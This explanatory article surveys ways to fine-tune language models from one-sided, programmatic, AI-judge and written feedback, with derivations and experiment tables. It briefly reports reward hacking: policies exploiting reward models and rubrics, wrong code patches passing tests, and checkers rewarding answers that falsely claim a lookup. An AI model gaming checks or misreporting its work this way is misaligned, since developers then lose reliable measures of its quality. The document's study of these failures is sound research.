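Sometimes a developer has only one kind of feedback. A writing app may record only the drafts users kept, while a complaints desk receives only reports of failures. DPO can't use either record, because it needs pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. KTO can learn from imbalanced data, but the experiments that introduced it always included some labels of each kind.

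A model can learn from praise alone more easily than from complaints alone. With only praise, training just raises the probability of the good responses, which is supervised fine-tuning. This has a natural stopping point because a probability can't exceed one.

Training on complaints alone has no such stopping point. The obvious loss for a bad response is $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of this loss with respect to the probability also grows without limit. But training changes the probability through *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For a one-token response, the gradient with respect to its logit is $1-\pi$, which never exceeds one but approaches it as the probability falls, so training keeps pushing the logit down at nearly full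 strength even after the model has stopped giving the response.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this loss to make a model forget biographies of fictional authors. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, is DPO with the chosen response removed, and its push against a bad response weakens as that response becomes less likely. This weakening can be slow, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the push still has two-thirds of its original strength when the response has become a thousand times less likely.

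### How PMPO learns from each kind of label

Google DeepMind's PMPO takes a different approach, deriving one update for good examples and another for bad ones from the same goal. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, treat success as an event that either happens or doesn't. Let $g(x,y)$ be the probability that a response is good, which is simply 1 or 0 if the feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Let $G(x)$ be the share of the reference model's responses that are good. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of its good responses is

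$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,g(x,y)}{G(x)}$$

PMPO trains the policy to match $q$ by maximising the average log-probability of responses drawn from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{G(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is *weighted likelihood*, in which each response counts in proportion to its chance of being good. With yes-or-no labels, bad responses have zero weight, so the update only trains the model to imitate the good ones.

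To learn from complaints, replace $g$ with $1-b$, where $b(x,y)$ is the probability that the response is bad. The right side becomes

$$\frac{1}{G(x)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[b(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the average log-probability of everything the reference model writes. Apart from a constant, it equals $-\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, so maximising it keeps the policy close to the reference model. The second term makes bad responses less likely. Let $B(x) = 1 - G(x)$ be the share of responses that are bad. Rescaling the expression, which doesn't change the best policy for the prompt, gives

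$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\,\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{B(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The KL term appears because the derivation treats good responses as all responses minus the bad ones, and it uses the reference model's distribution to represent all responses. Good examples don't need the term because they already show where the policy should put its probability. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference model's responses, so the penalty is heavy if the policy assigns very low probability to a response that the reference model often produces.

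The weight $1/B(x)$ is 2 if half the responses are bad and 100 if one in a hundred is. PMPO replaces it with a single setting, $\beta$, for all prompts, which is simpler but constrains the policy too weakly on prompts where failures are rare. When a developer has both good and bad examples, PMPO adds the two updates, weighting the good examples by $\alpha$ and the bad ones by $1-\alpha$.

### Where the freed probability goes

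Take three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Users mark only C as bad. The failure rate is 0.2, so the correct KL weight is 5. If training adjusts the three logits directly in small steps, the probabilities change as follows:

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| No constraint, when C reaches 1% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
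| No constraint, when C reaches 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| KL weight of 5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| KL weight of 10 | 56% | 33% | 11% |

Without the constraint, B loses two-thirds of its probability although nobody complained about it. Each update raises the other responses' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so A, which starts ahead of B, increases its lead. With a KL weight of 5, the policy drops C and keeps A and B in their original ratio. A weight of 10 is too high and leaves some of C, while below 5 the objective again has no maximum.

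NPO doesn't solve this problem. In this example, it moves the policy along the same path as the unconstrained loss, but more slowly, because it changes the size of each update but not its direction. The same is true of RIFT's penalty, which uses the bad response's probability instead of its log-probability.

If users had instead approved every A and B, imitation would also have led to 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. Praise and complaints therefore contain the same information when the labels are complete. They differ when labels are missing, because training on praise treats anything unrated as rejected, while training on complaints treats it as approved. For example, if users praise A and nobody rates B, imitation gives A all the probability. If B is bad too but users complain only about C, B rises to 37.5%.

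A developer with only a few comparisons can try using them to label other responses. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) use a small set of pairs to learn a score threshold, then label unpaired responses above it good and those below it bad. Their Mistral 7B model, trained with 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs, beat strong baselines trained with 10%.

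### PMPO's experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. The policy proposed four actions at a time, and a learned value function marked the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. PMPO learned the tasks from accepted actions, rejected actions or both. The value of $\beta$ made little difference with accepted actions alone, but with rejected actions alone PMPO needed a $\beta$ above 1 and could quickly collapse without the KL term. The team normally set $\beta$ to 2 for rejections, which is the value the formula gives when half the actions are bad.

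The effect was largest for a robot that stacked objects. The researchers had recordings of 140,000 attempts but used accept and reject labels for only the first 40,000. They estimated the KL term by training the policy to imitate all the recordings.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all recordings | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Accepted actions, plus imitation of all recordings | 26 |
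| Rejected actions, plus imitation of all recordings | 77 |
| Both kinds, plus imitation of all recordings | 93 |

Rejections were valuable here because they cancelled the bad behaviour that imitation would otherwise have copied. But the imitation term also used 100,000 unlabelled recordings, which must have contained plenty of good behaviour, so the robot did not learn from failures alone. The researchers also say they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

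For language, they trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 chat prompts. They ranked four responses to each prompt with a reward model, then used the top two as accepted examples and the bottom two as rejected ones. Training on accepted responses, rejected responses or both raised the reward. Using both was fastest, at a speed competitive with DPO. Training on rejected responses alone again needed a $\beta$ above 1 to be stable. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on both to the original, although its win rate fell later in training as the policy began to exploit the reward model. As in KTO's experiments, the labels came from comparisons, so a rejection showed that a response ranked in the bottom two of four, which is more informative than an isolated complaint.

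### Training on wrong answers alone

A program can check answers to math problems, so researchers can discard the right answers and train a model only on the wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems eight times, and training either raised the probability of right answers or lowered the probability of wrong ones. The results below are the percentages of test problems that the model solved in a single attempt or at least once in 256 attempts.

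| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced almost all of the improvement on a single attempt. It also preserved the variety that helps when a model can try many times, whereas training on right answers concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since the test has only 30 problems.

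Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty and found that training worked better without one, which seems to contradict PMPO. Their model probably made fewer mistakes as it improved, so the push away from wrong answers weakened. PMPO rejected two of every four responses however good they were, so the push away from rejected responses continued. Zhu and colleagues' model still got worse when training on wrong answers continued for hundreds of steps, but adding right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

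This training is also less one-sided than it looks. The checker graded every attempt, so an answer that escaped a penalty was known to be right. *NFT* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by treating the old policy as a mixture of a policy that gives right answers and one that gives wrong answers:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = s\,\pi_{\text{right}} + (1-s)\,\pi_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the success rate $s$ is known, learning what wrong answers look like also determines the policy that gives right ones. But a company that records only complaints doesn't know $s$, because it has no count of satisfied customers.

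Training on wrong answers alone also requires a model that already has good alternatives to them. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on unfamiliar logic puzzles. On a mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8% to 68.7% when trained on wrong answers alone and to 70.3% when trained on right answers alone. On the puzzles, it started at 1.5% and stayed there with wrong answers alone, but reached 24.8% with right answers alone and 42.6% with both. Suppressing a wrong answer helps if the next most likely answer is right, but on the puzzles that answer was usually wrong too.

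GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt fails, but giving every failure the same penalty can be worse. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that a fixed penalty on such prompts can make training collapse, with a surge in wrong answers. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small fixed penalty with a graded one, which was larger for attempts where the model was relatively uncertain early on. Such attempts were more common on problems that the model was about to solve. On AIME 2024, the graded penalty scored 29.9% on a single attempt, close to ordinary GRPO's 28.3%. The fixed penalty scored about 20 points lower than the graded one, at roughly 10%, barely above the untrained model's 8.6%. The graded penalty therefore mostly avoided the damage caused by the fixed one. Its gain over GRPO was larger with 256 attempts, where it solved 80% of the problems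 and GRPO solved 70%, although each figure comes from a single training run.

Results from training on bad examples alone may not explain what those examples do in ordinary training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether each part of an update moved a model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. When they trained only on bad examples, those examples steadily moved the model in that direction. In PPO and GRPO, the good examples moved it in that direction and the bad ones pushed against them, which may help the model keep exploring.

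### What a rejection leaves unspecified

A rejection doesn't specify a better response. In PMPO the model gets that guidance from the reference model, and in the mathematics experiments it relies on its existing knowledge. How much a model learns from a rejection therefore depends on which response is rejected. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found in multiple-choice experiments that a model learned more from plausible wrong answers than from implausible ones. Training on right answers alone barely reduced the probability of those plausible mistakes, so praise can't fully replace complaints.

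A rejection also applies to the whole response, even if only one step was wrong. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning from Mistakes* how much good material a rejected response can contain. They trained models to imitate reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on mathematics tests after imitating failed mathematics solutions, the same as after imitating successful ones. On general reasoning tests, it averaged 66.2% after imitating the failed solutions and 51.4% after imitating the successful ones. Some of the failed solutions may have been sound, however, since an AI judge classified 71% of them as "evaluation system" errors, which suggests problems with the grading.

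Training a model to make a failed response less likely can also make the valid steps in it less likely. If a tenant gives a thumbs-down to a note about the boiler, they may object to the greeting, the length or a missing date. Training on that label alone also makes the model less likely to write that the boiler has broken, which every good version of the note has to say. *ResRL* (2026) tries to limit this problem by weakening the penalty on content that wrong responses share with right ones, which requires some right responses for comparison.

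## Does the feedback have to come from people?

Neither the DPO loss nor the KTO loss depends on who gave a label, so a program can mark an answer as good and a language model can pick the better of two responses. AI models supplied much of the feedback in the experiments described so far, including every judgement in UltraFeedback.

### Rewards from programs

Developers call a reward *verifiable* when a program can compute it by checking the response. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and check the outputs. If a solution passes seven tests out of ten, the developer can record either a fail or a score of 0.7. KTO can use the fail, QRPO can use the score, and GRPO can use either.

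According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from an open training recipe called Tülu 3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. RLVR is now used well beyond mathematics and code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model, describes a single RLVR stage that also covers office work, search, safety and chat. The research group Epoch AI describes reinforcement learning environments, which combine tasks with a way to score attempts, as central to how leading companies train their models. It cites a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year.

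The term "verifiable" is now used loosely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that checks are exact in mathematics and code, but nearly everywhere else they are proxies, such as another model's verdict or a rubric (a list of criteria). *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that rewards for agents that work through many steps are sparse and hard to verify, which can make training stall or collapse.

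Automatic checks are not always exact. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but Gupta and Joshi report that the checkers also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". On general science questions, the checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

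### Marking each step of a solution

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, label each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. They define an implied reward for step $s_k$, given the prompt and the steps before it:

$$h_\theta(x,s_k) = \log\pi_\theta(s_k\mid x,s_{<k}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k\mid x,s_{<k})$$

They then apply the KTO loss twice, once to whole solutions and once to steps, and add the results:

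$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-KTO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_s - v_{\text{step}}(x,s_k)\big]$$

Here $v_{\text{step}}$ is KTO's value function applied to the step's implied reward, with a separate reference point for steps. Suppose a solution has four valid steps and then a fifth with an error that makes the answer wrong. The first term makes the whole solution less likely. The second makes the four valid steps more likely and the fifth less likely.

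The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem in a large collection of school and competition mathematics. A program checked the final answers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used a reference solution to mark the steps. Lin and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For every method, they took at most two pairs of right and wrong solutions per problem in each round. The table shows the percentage of problems the model then solved in one attempt.

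| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 35.0 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 53.8 | 30.0 |
| IRPO, a pairwise method based on DPO | 55.4 | 35.0 |
| KTO | 60.6 | 35.0 |
| Step-KTO | 63.2 | 47.5 |

KTO with final-answer labels alone accounts for 7.2 of the 9.8 points in the paper's headline gain, from 53.4% to 63.2%. The remaining 2.6 points are 13 problems out of 500, and a score on a test of that size has a standard error of about two points. Step-KTO's lead on the AMC test is five problems out of only 40.

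Every method trained on the same number of solutions, so extra solutions can't explain the gain. But Step-KTO added several labels to each solution, so its labels were both finer and more numerous. No baseline gave every step the final answer's label, which would have tested the effect of more labels without more information.

The smaller model also seems to have gained partly from the knowledge of the much larger model that labeled its steps. After one round, Step-KTO scored 3.2 points higher than KTO on MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.6 and 1.0 points higher with two 70-billion-parameter models, which were as large as the model that labeled their steps. However, the larger models had less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

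Step labels improved the reasoning only slightly. Before training, 27.3% of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH-500 had at least one faulty step in their reasoning, as judged by another AI model. KTO reduced this to 21.1%, and Step-KTO, which adds step labels, reduced it to 19.9%.

### Testing each function in a program

Code divides more naturally into parts that a program can check. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, treat each function in a program as a step and label it by running tests. Their loss is

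$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in M}\big(\lambda_{z_i} - v_i\big)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of functions in the program, $M$ is the set of functions that have working tests, and $z_i$ is the pass or fail label of function $i$. The value $v_i$ is KTO's value function applied to that function's tokens, and $\gamma$, normally 1, is the weight on the function labels. A function without a working test adds nothing to the second term.

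To build the data, a 32-billion-parameter coding model split reference solutions to programming exercises into functions and wrote tests for each one. The model in training received the program with the function bodies removed and filled them in eight times. To label a function it wrote, the researchers inserted that function into the reference program, where every other function was correct, and ran the function's tests. They labeled the whole program using the exercise's original tests. They kept at most one passing and one failing attempt per problem.

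The KTO baseline used the same programs without the function labels. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved on the two hardest benchmarks:

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| KTO plus function labels | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| The same, ignoring labels that conflict with the program's result | 11.5 | 11.9 |
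| The same, adding labels for programs with one tested function | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Function labels alone | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The paper reports relative gains over KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%, which are 1.3 and 1.1 points in absolute terms. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the gain there is two problems. Still, function labels improved on plain KTO on both benchmarks in all three training runs, each with a different random seed. On five other benchmarks, the two methods' averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

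The improvement doesn't seem to come from having more labels. By default, the researchers used function labels only for programs with at least two tested functions. Adding programs with one tested function gave the model more labels, but the improvement disappeared. When a program consists of a single function, that function's label usually repeats the program's result.

The useful labels were mainly those that contradicted the program's result. In one case, a task-scheduling program passed all the original tests although one of its functions gave wrong results for some inputs. Ignoring such conflicts removed most of the benefit, even though the remaining labels showed which functions had failed in many of the failing programs. Part of the gain may therefore come from better testing. A developer might get some of that gain with ordinary KTO by labelling a program bad whenever any of its functions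 fails. These comparisons depend on a few problems, so they are only suggestive.

A repair experiment gives stronger evidence that the labels locate the faults. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing functions with reference versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

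The researchers also tried replacing the test results with predictions from an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests and judged whether the function would pass. It was right for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, so almost half of the correct functions were labeled as failing. The loss could be computed from these labels just as it could from the real ones, but the model trained on them solved only 9.5% of BigCodeBench Hard, less than before training.

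### AI judges and their biases

No test exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers often use an AI judge. Depending on its instructions, the judge can produce preference pairs, good-or-bad labels or scores.

Song describes several methods in which a model provides the feedback. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an existing model to compare responses. In Constitutional AI, a model produces the preference labels by criticising and revising responses according to written principles. Self-rewarding language models judge their own responses during training.

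Judges' mistakes are often systematic. Song reports that judges tend to prefer longer answers, the first answer listed, and text from their own model family. Developers can present each pair in both orders, adjust for length, or use a judge from a different family.

Recent studies differ on how strongly judges prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such preference in 21 judges on one chat benchmark, but warned against generalising from it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favoured longer answers, while one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some strongly preferred a wordier version of the same answer. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's bias on the task they want it to judge.

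Asking several judges helps less than one might hope, because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

If a developer has human labels for a small set of pairs, the judge can label the same pairs, and the disagreements show how it is biased. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this into DPO. Their method, DB-DPO, starts with the loss on a large set of AI-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of the error that the judge introduces:

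$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

The sum runs over the $n$ pairs that people labelled, and $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences between the responses that people labelled and those in the large set.

To see what the correction does, write $u$ for $\beta$ times the gap between the implied rewards of responses A and B. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ if the label favours A and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ if it favours B. When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero. When the judge picks A and the person picks B, it is

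$$-\log\sigma(u) + \log\sigma(-u) = -u$$

Subtracting this adds $u$ to the loss, so training lowers $u$ and moves the policy towards B. If the judge favours long summaries, disagreements will mostly involve pairs in which the longer summary is worse, and the correction will push against length. But the push on each of these pairs stays the same strength as $u$ falls, so a flexible model could keep lowering the loss by exaggerating its preferences on a few pairs. The paper's theory avoids this by assuming rewards are bounded.

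Xia and colleagues tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased. These judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows the percentage of times the trained model's output beat a comparison text.

| Task | Bias added to the judge | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
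| Positive film reviews | Towards the first response | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries | Towards longer text | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue | Towards text the judge itself finds likely | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% even when only 5% of the labels were trusted.

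The trusted labels in these experiments came from models rather than directly from people. A sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators on the other two tasks. The same models judged the results in the table. When a separate GPT model was the judge, the gains fell to 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue. The experiments therefore show that the method can move a policy from one model's preferences towards another's. Whether a small set of human labels would work as well depends partly on how much the people disagree with each other.

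### Asking about one criterion at a time

A good-or-bad label leaves out the reason for the judgment. To address this, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes *binary flexible feedback*, in which each label answers a yes-or-no question about a named criterion, such as "Is this note to the landlord clear?" The answer has a definite meaning, as a verifiable reward does, but the criterion can be anything a person might care about.

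The NVIDIA researchers found no existing data in this form, so they used a language model to extract criteria from comments people wrote about 40,821 pairs of responses. They kept a criterion only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million extracted judgements to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, the majority agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

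They then trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no", given a prompt, a response and a criterion. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log p(\text{yes}\mid x,y,c) - \log p(\text{no}\mid x,y,c)$$

where $c$ is the criterion. This reward model picked the better response more often than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, scoring 83.6% against 78.5% on RM-Bench and 76.3% against 68.9% on JudgeBench. But the researchers gave it a suitable criterion for each category of test question, which the Bradley-Terry model could not use. When the criterion was always accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, so much of the advantage came from knowing what to look for.

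Scoring one response at a time also avoids bias towards the response shown first. On JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues found that one competing judge, which compares responses side by side, was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

The team also used binary flexible feedback to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, with GRPO. Its score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley-Terry reward model. The reward model for the first run reasoned at length before answering, while the Bradley-Terry model gave a score immediately, so the difference in results may not be due to the feedback alone.

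### What a check leaves out

A check can establish only the property it tests. A program that counts words will approve a rude note to the landlord if it is short enough. A mathematics checker gives full marks to a response with the right number even if it insults the user or falsely claims to have looked the answer up. Correctness is therefore not evidence of good tone, honesty or harmlessness, and rewarding it doesn't directly train the policy to improve them. Even formal proof checking has this limit. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

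Developers can measure more by combining different kinds of checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines program checks on some rubric criteria with AI judges' assessments of others to produce one score for GRPO. If programs can check every criterion, the method reduces to RLVR.

The list of criteria can still leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong AI judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the model as it was before training. The gains were mostly on criteria, such as completeness, that a response meets by including something. A more accurate judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric did not cover some of the ways the responses had become worse.

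## Can written comments, edits and corrections be used?

A written comment can explain what is wrong with a response and how to fix it, but none of the losses described so far accepts text as feedback. Developers must therefore convert comments into pairs, labels or scores, or use another kind of training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders the options by how much of the comment they keep, from training on its full text to reducing it to a single number.

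### One comment, three routes

Suppose the tenant asks for the note to the landlord, and the model writes, "Dear Sir, the boiler stopped working. Please could you arrange a repair?" The tenant comments, "Say how long it has been broken."

The simplest method is to have a model read the comment and convert it into a label or score, such as "bad" or two out of five. Like a thumbs-down, the result counts against the whole note and doesn't show what was missing. *Text2Grad* (2025) keeps more detail by training a reward model to write a critique and mark parts of the response as positive or negative. That would help if the tenant disliked a phrase, but here the note left something out, so there is no phrase to mark.

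The developer can also have the model revise the note: "Dear Sir, the boiler stopped working on [date]. Please could you arrange a repair?" The developer can then train the model to imitate this version, or give DPO both versions with the revision as the preferred one. The two notes are identical up to the word "working", so the implied rewards of those words cancel in the DPO loss, and training acts only on what comes after. The pair therefore shows where and how the note was corrected, but not whether the tenant wanted a date or just a longer note. The revision can also introduce mistakes. The model has no information about when the boiler broke, and if it writes "on Monday", training on the revision teaches the policy to make up dates.

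The third route is *self-distillation*, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes the comment and the student's doesn't. In the version that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call SDPO, the teacher doesn't write a new note. The developer calculates which tokens the teacher and the student would each expect at every point in the original note, and trains the student to match the teacher:

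$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $f$ is the comment and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the note before token $t$. The training code treats the teacher's distribution as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round. With invented probabilities, the signal might look like this:

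| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear", at the start | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Full stop, after "working" | 80% | 10% | −2.1 |
| "on", after "working" | 2% | 60% | +3.4 |

Training leaves the greeting unchanged and makes the model more likely to continue with a date. The teacher is given the full comment, but the student learns only how the comment changes the teacher's predictions, including any changes that result from misinterpreting it.

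Training on labels derived from comments, or on pairs of originals and revisions, is still preference-based, but the feedback must first be converted into those labels or pairs. Training a model to imitate revisions is supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation differs from both because it needs no label, comparison or example answer. Hübotter and colleagues show that its gradient is that of a reinforcement learning update with a separate advantage for every token. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) also shows that, under idealised assumptions, self-distillation on users' follow-up messages implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward.

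*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce each response given the comment it received. A developer can then ask the model for the kind of response that earns praise. *HelpSteer3* (2025) uses comments and edits from more than 7,000 annotators to train separate models that criticise and edit responses after the main model has written them.

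### Revisions based on people's comments

Training on revisions goes back at least to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach directly with training on ordinary preference pairs. Annotators read pairs of long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about news articles, Wikipedia pages, research papers and restaurant reviews. They chose the better answer, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, producing 1,303 small improvements from 277 answers.

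The researchers trained the model on different parts of these data. Four people then compared the answers the trained models gave to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Final rewrites, imitated | 1377 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 |
| Original answer paired with its first edit | 1525 |
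| Original answer paired with its final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every version paired with the next | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the model trained on every step, rated 1634, would win about 73% of comparisons with the model trained on ordinary pairs, rated 1465. The confidence interval for the gap between their ratings is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Writing comments added little time, since annotators took 455 seconds to compare and comment on two answers and 419 seconds just to compare them.

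Training the model to imitate the rewrites made no difference, although 277 examples may be too few for imitation to work. Training it on pairs of rewrites and originals helped much more. But revisions can be risky training data for DPO because the two responses in a pair are very similar. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on the stepwise pairs could fail catastrophically. For all the revision pairs, they instead used a loss from the APO family that did best in validation.

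The experiment also doesn't show how much the human comments contributed, because it didn't include a model trained on revisions that Llama made without them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without feedback. On naturalistic data, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it. For a small model, the figures were 26% and 53%. Comments improved the revisions, but the large model could make most of the corrections without them.

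### Three ways to learn from an edit

When a user edits a response, the developer gets a revision from the person who wanted the response. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit provides three kinds of feedback. If a tenant changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Anna" in a drafted note, the edited note is an example to imitate, the two versions form a preference pair, and the amount of text changed is a score that training can lower.

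The edit cost is the crudest of the three because a tiny edit, such as correcting one digit in a phone number, may matter far more than a larger one, such as rewriting a greeting. Misra and colleagues analysed training on this cost in theory but didn't test it because it was hard to implement.

They did test imitation and DPO, on summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited the responses to fit hidden preferences, such as bullet points or an informal tone. "Thorough" users corrected every mismatch with their preferences, while "partial" users corrected only some. After training, each model wrote for a thorough user. The table shows how much that user still had to change, relative to the response's length, so lower is better.

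| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better on summaries when the edits were thorough, which makes sense because a partly corrected response is still a flawed example. DPO needs only the edited version to be better than the original, and it did better than imitation with both kinds of partial edits. But with thorough edits to summaries, the model did worse after DPO than with no training. The DPO models also often repeated text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before scoring.

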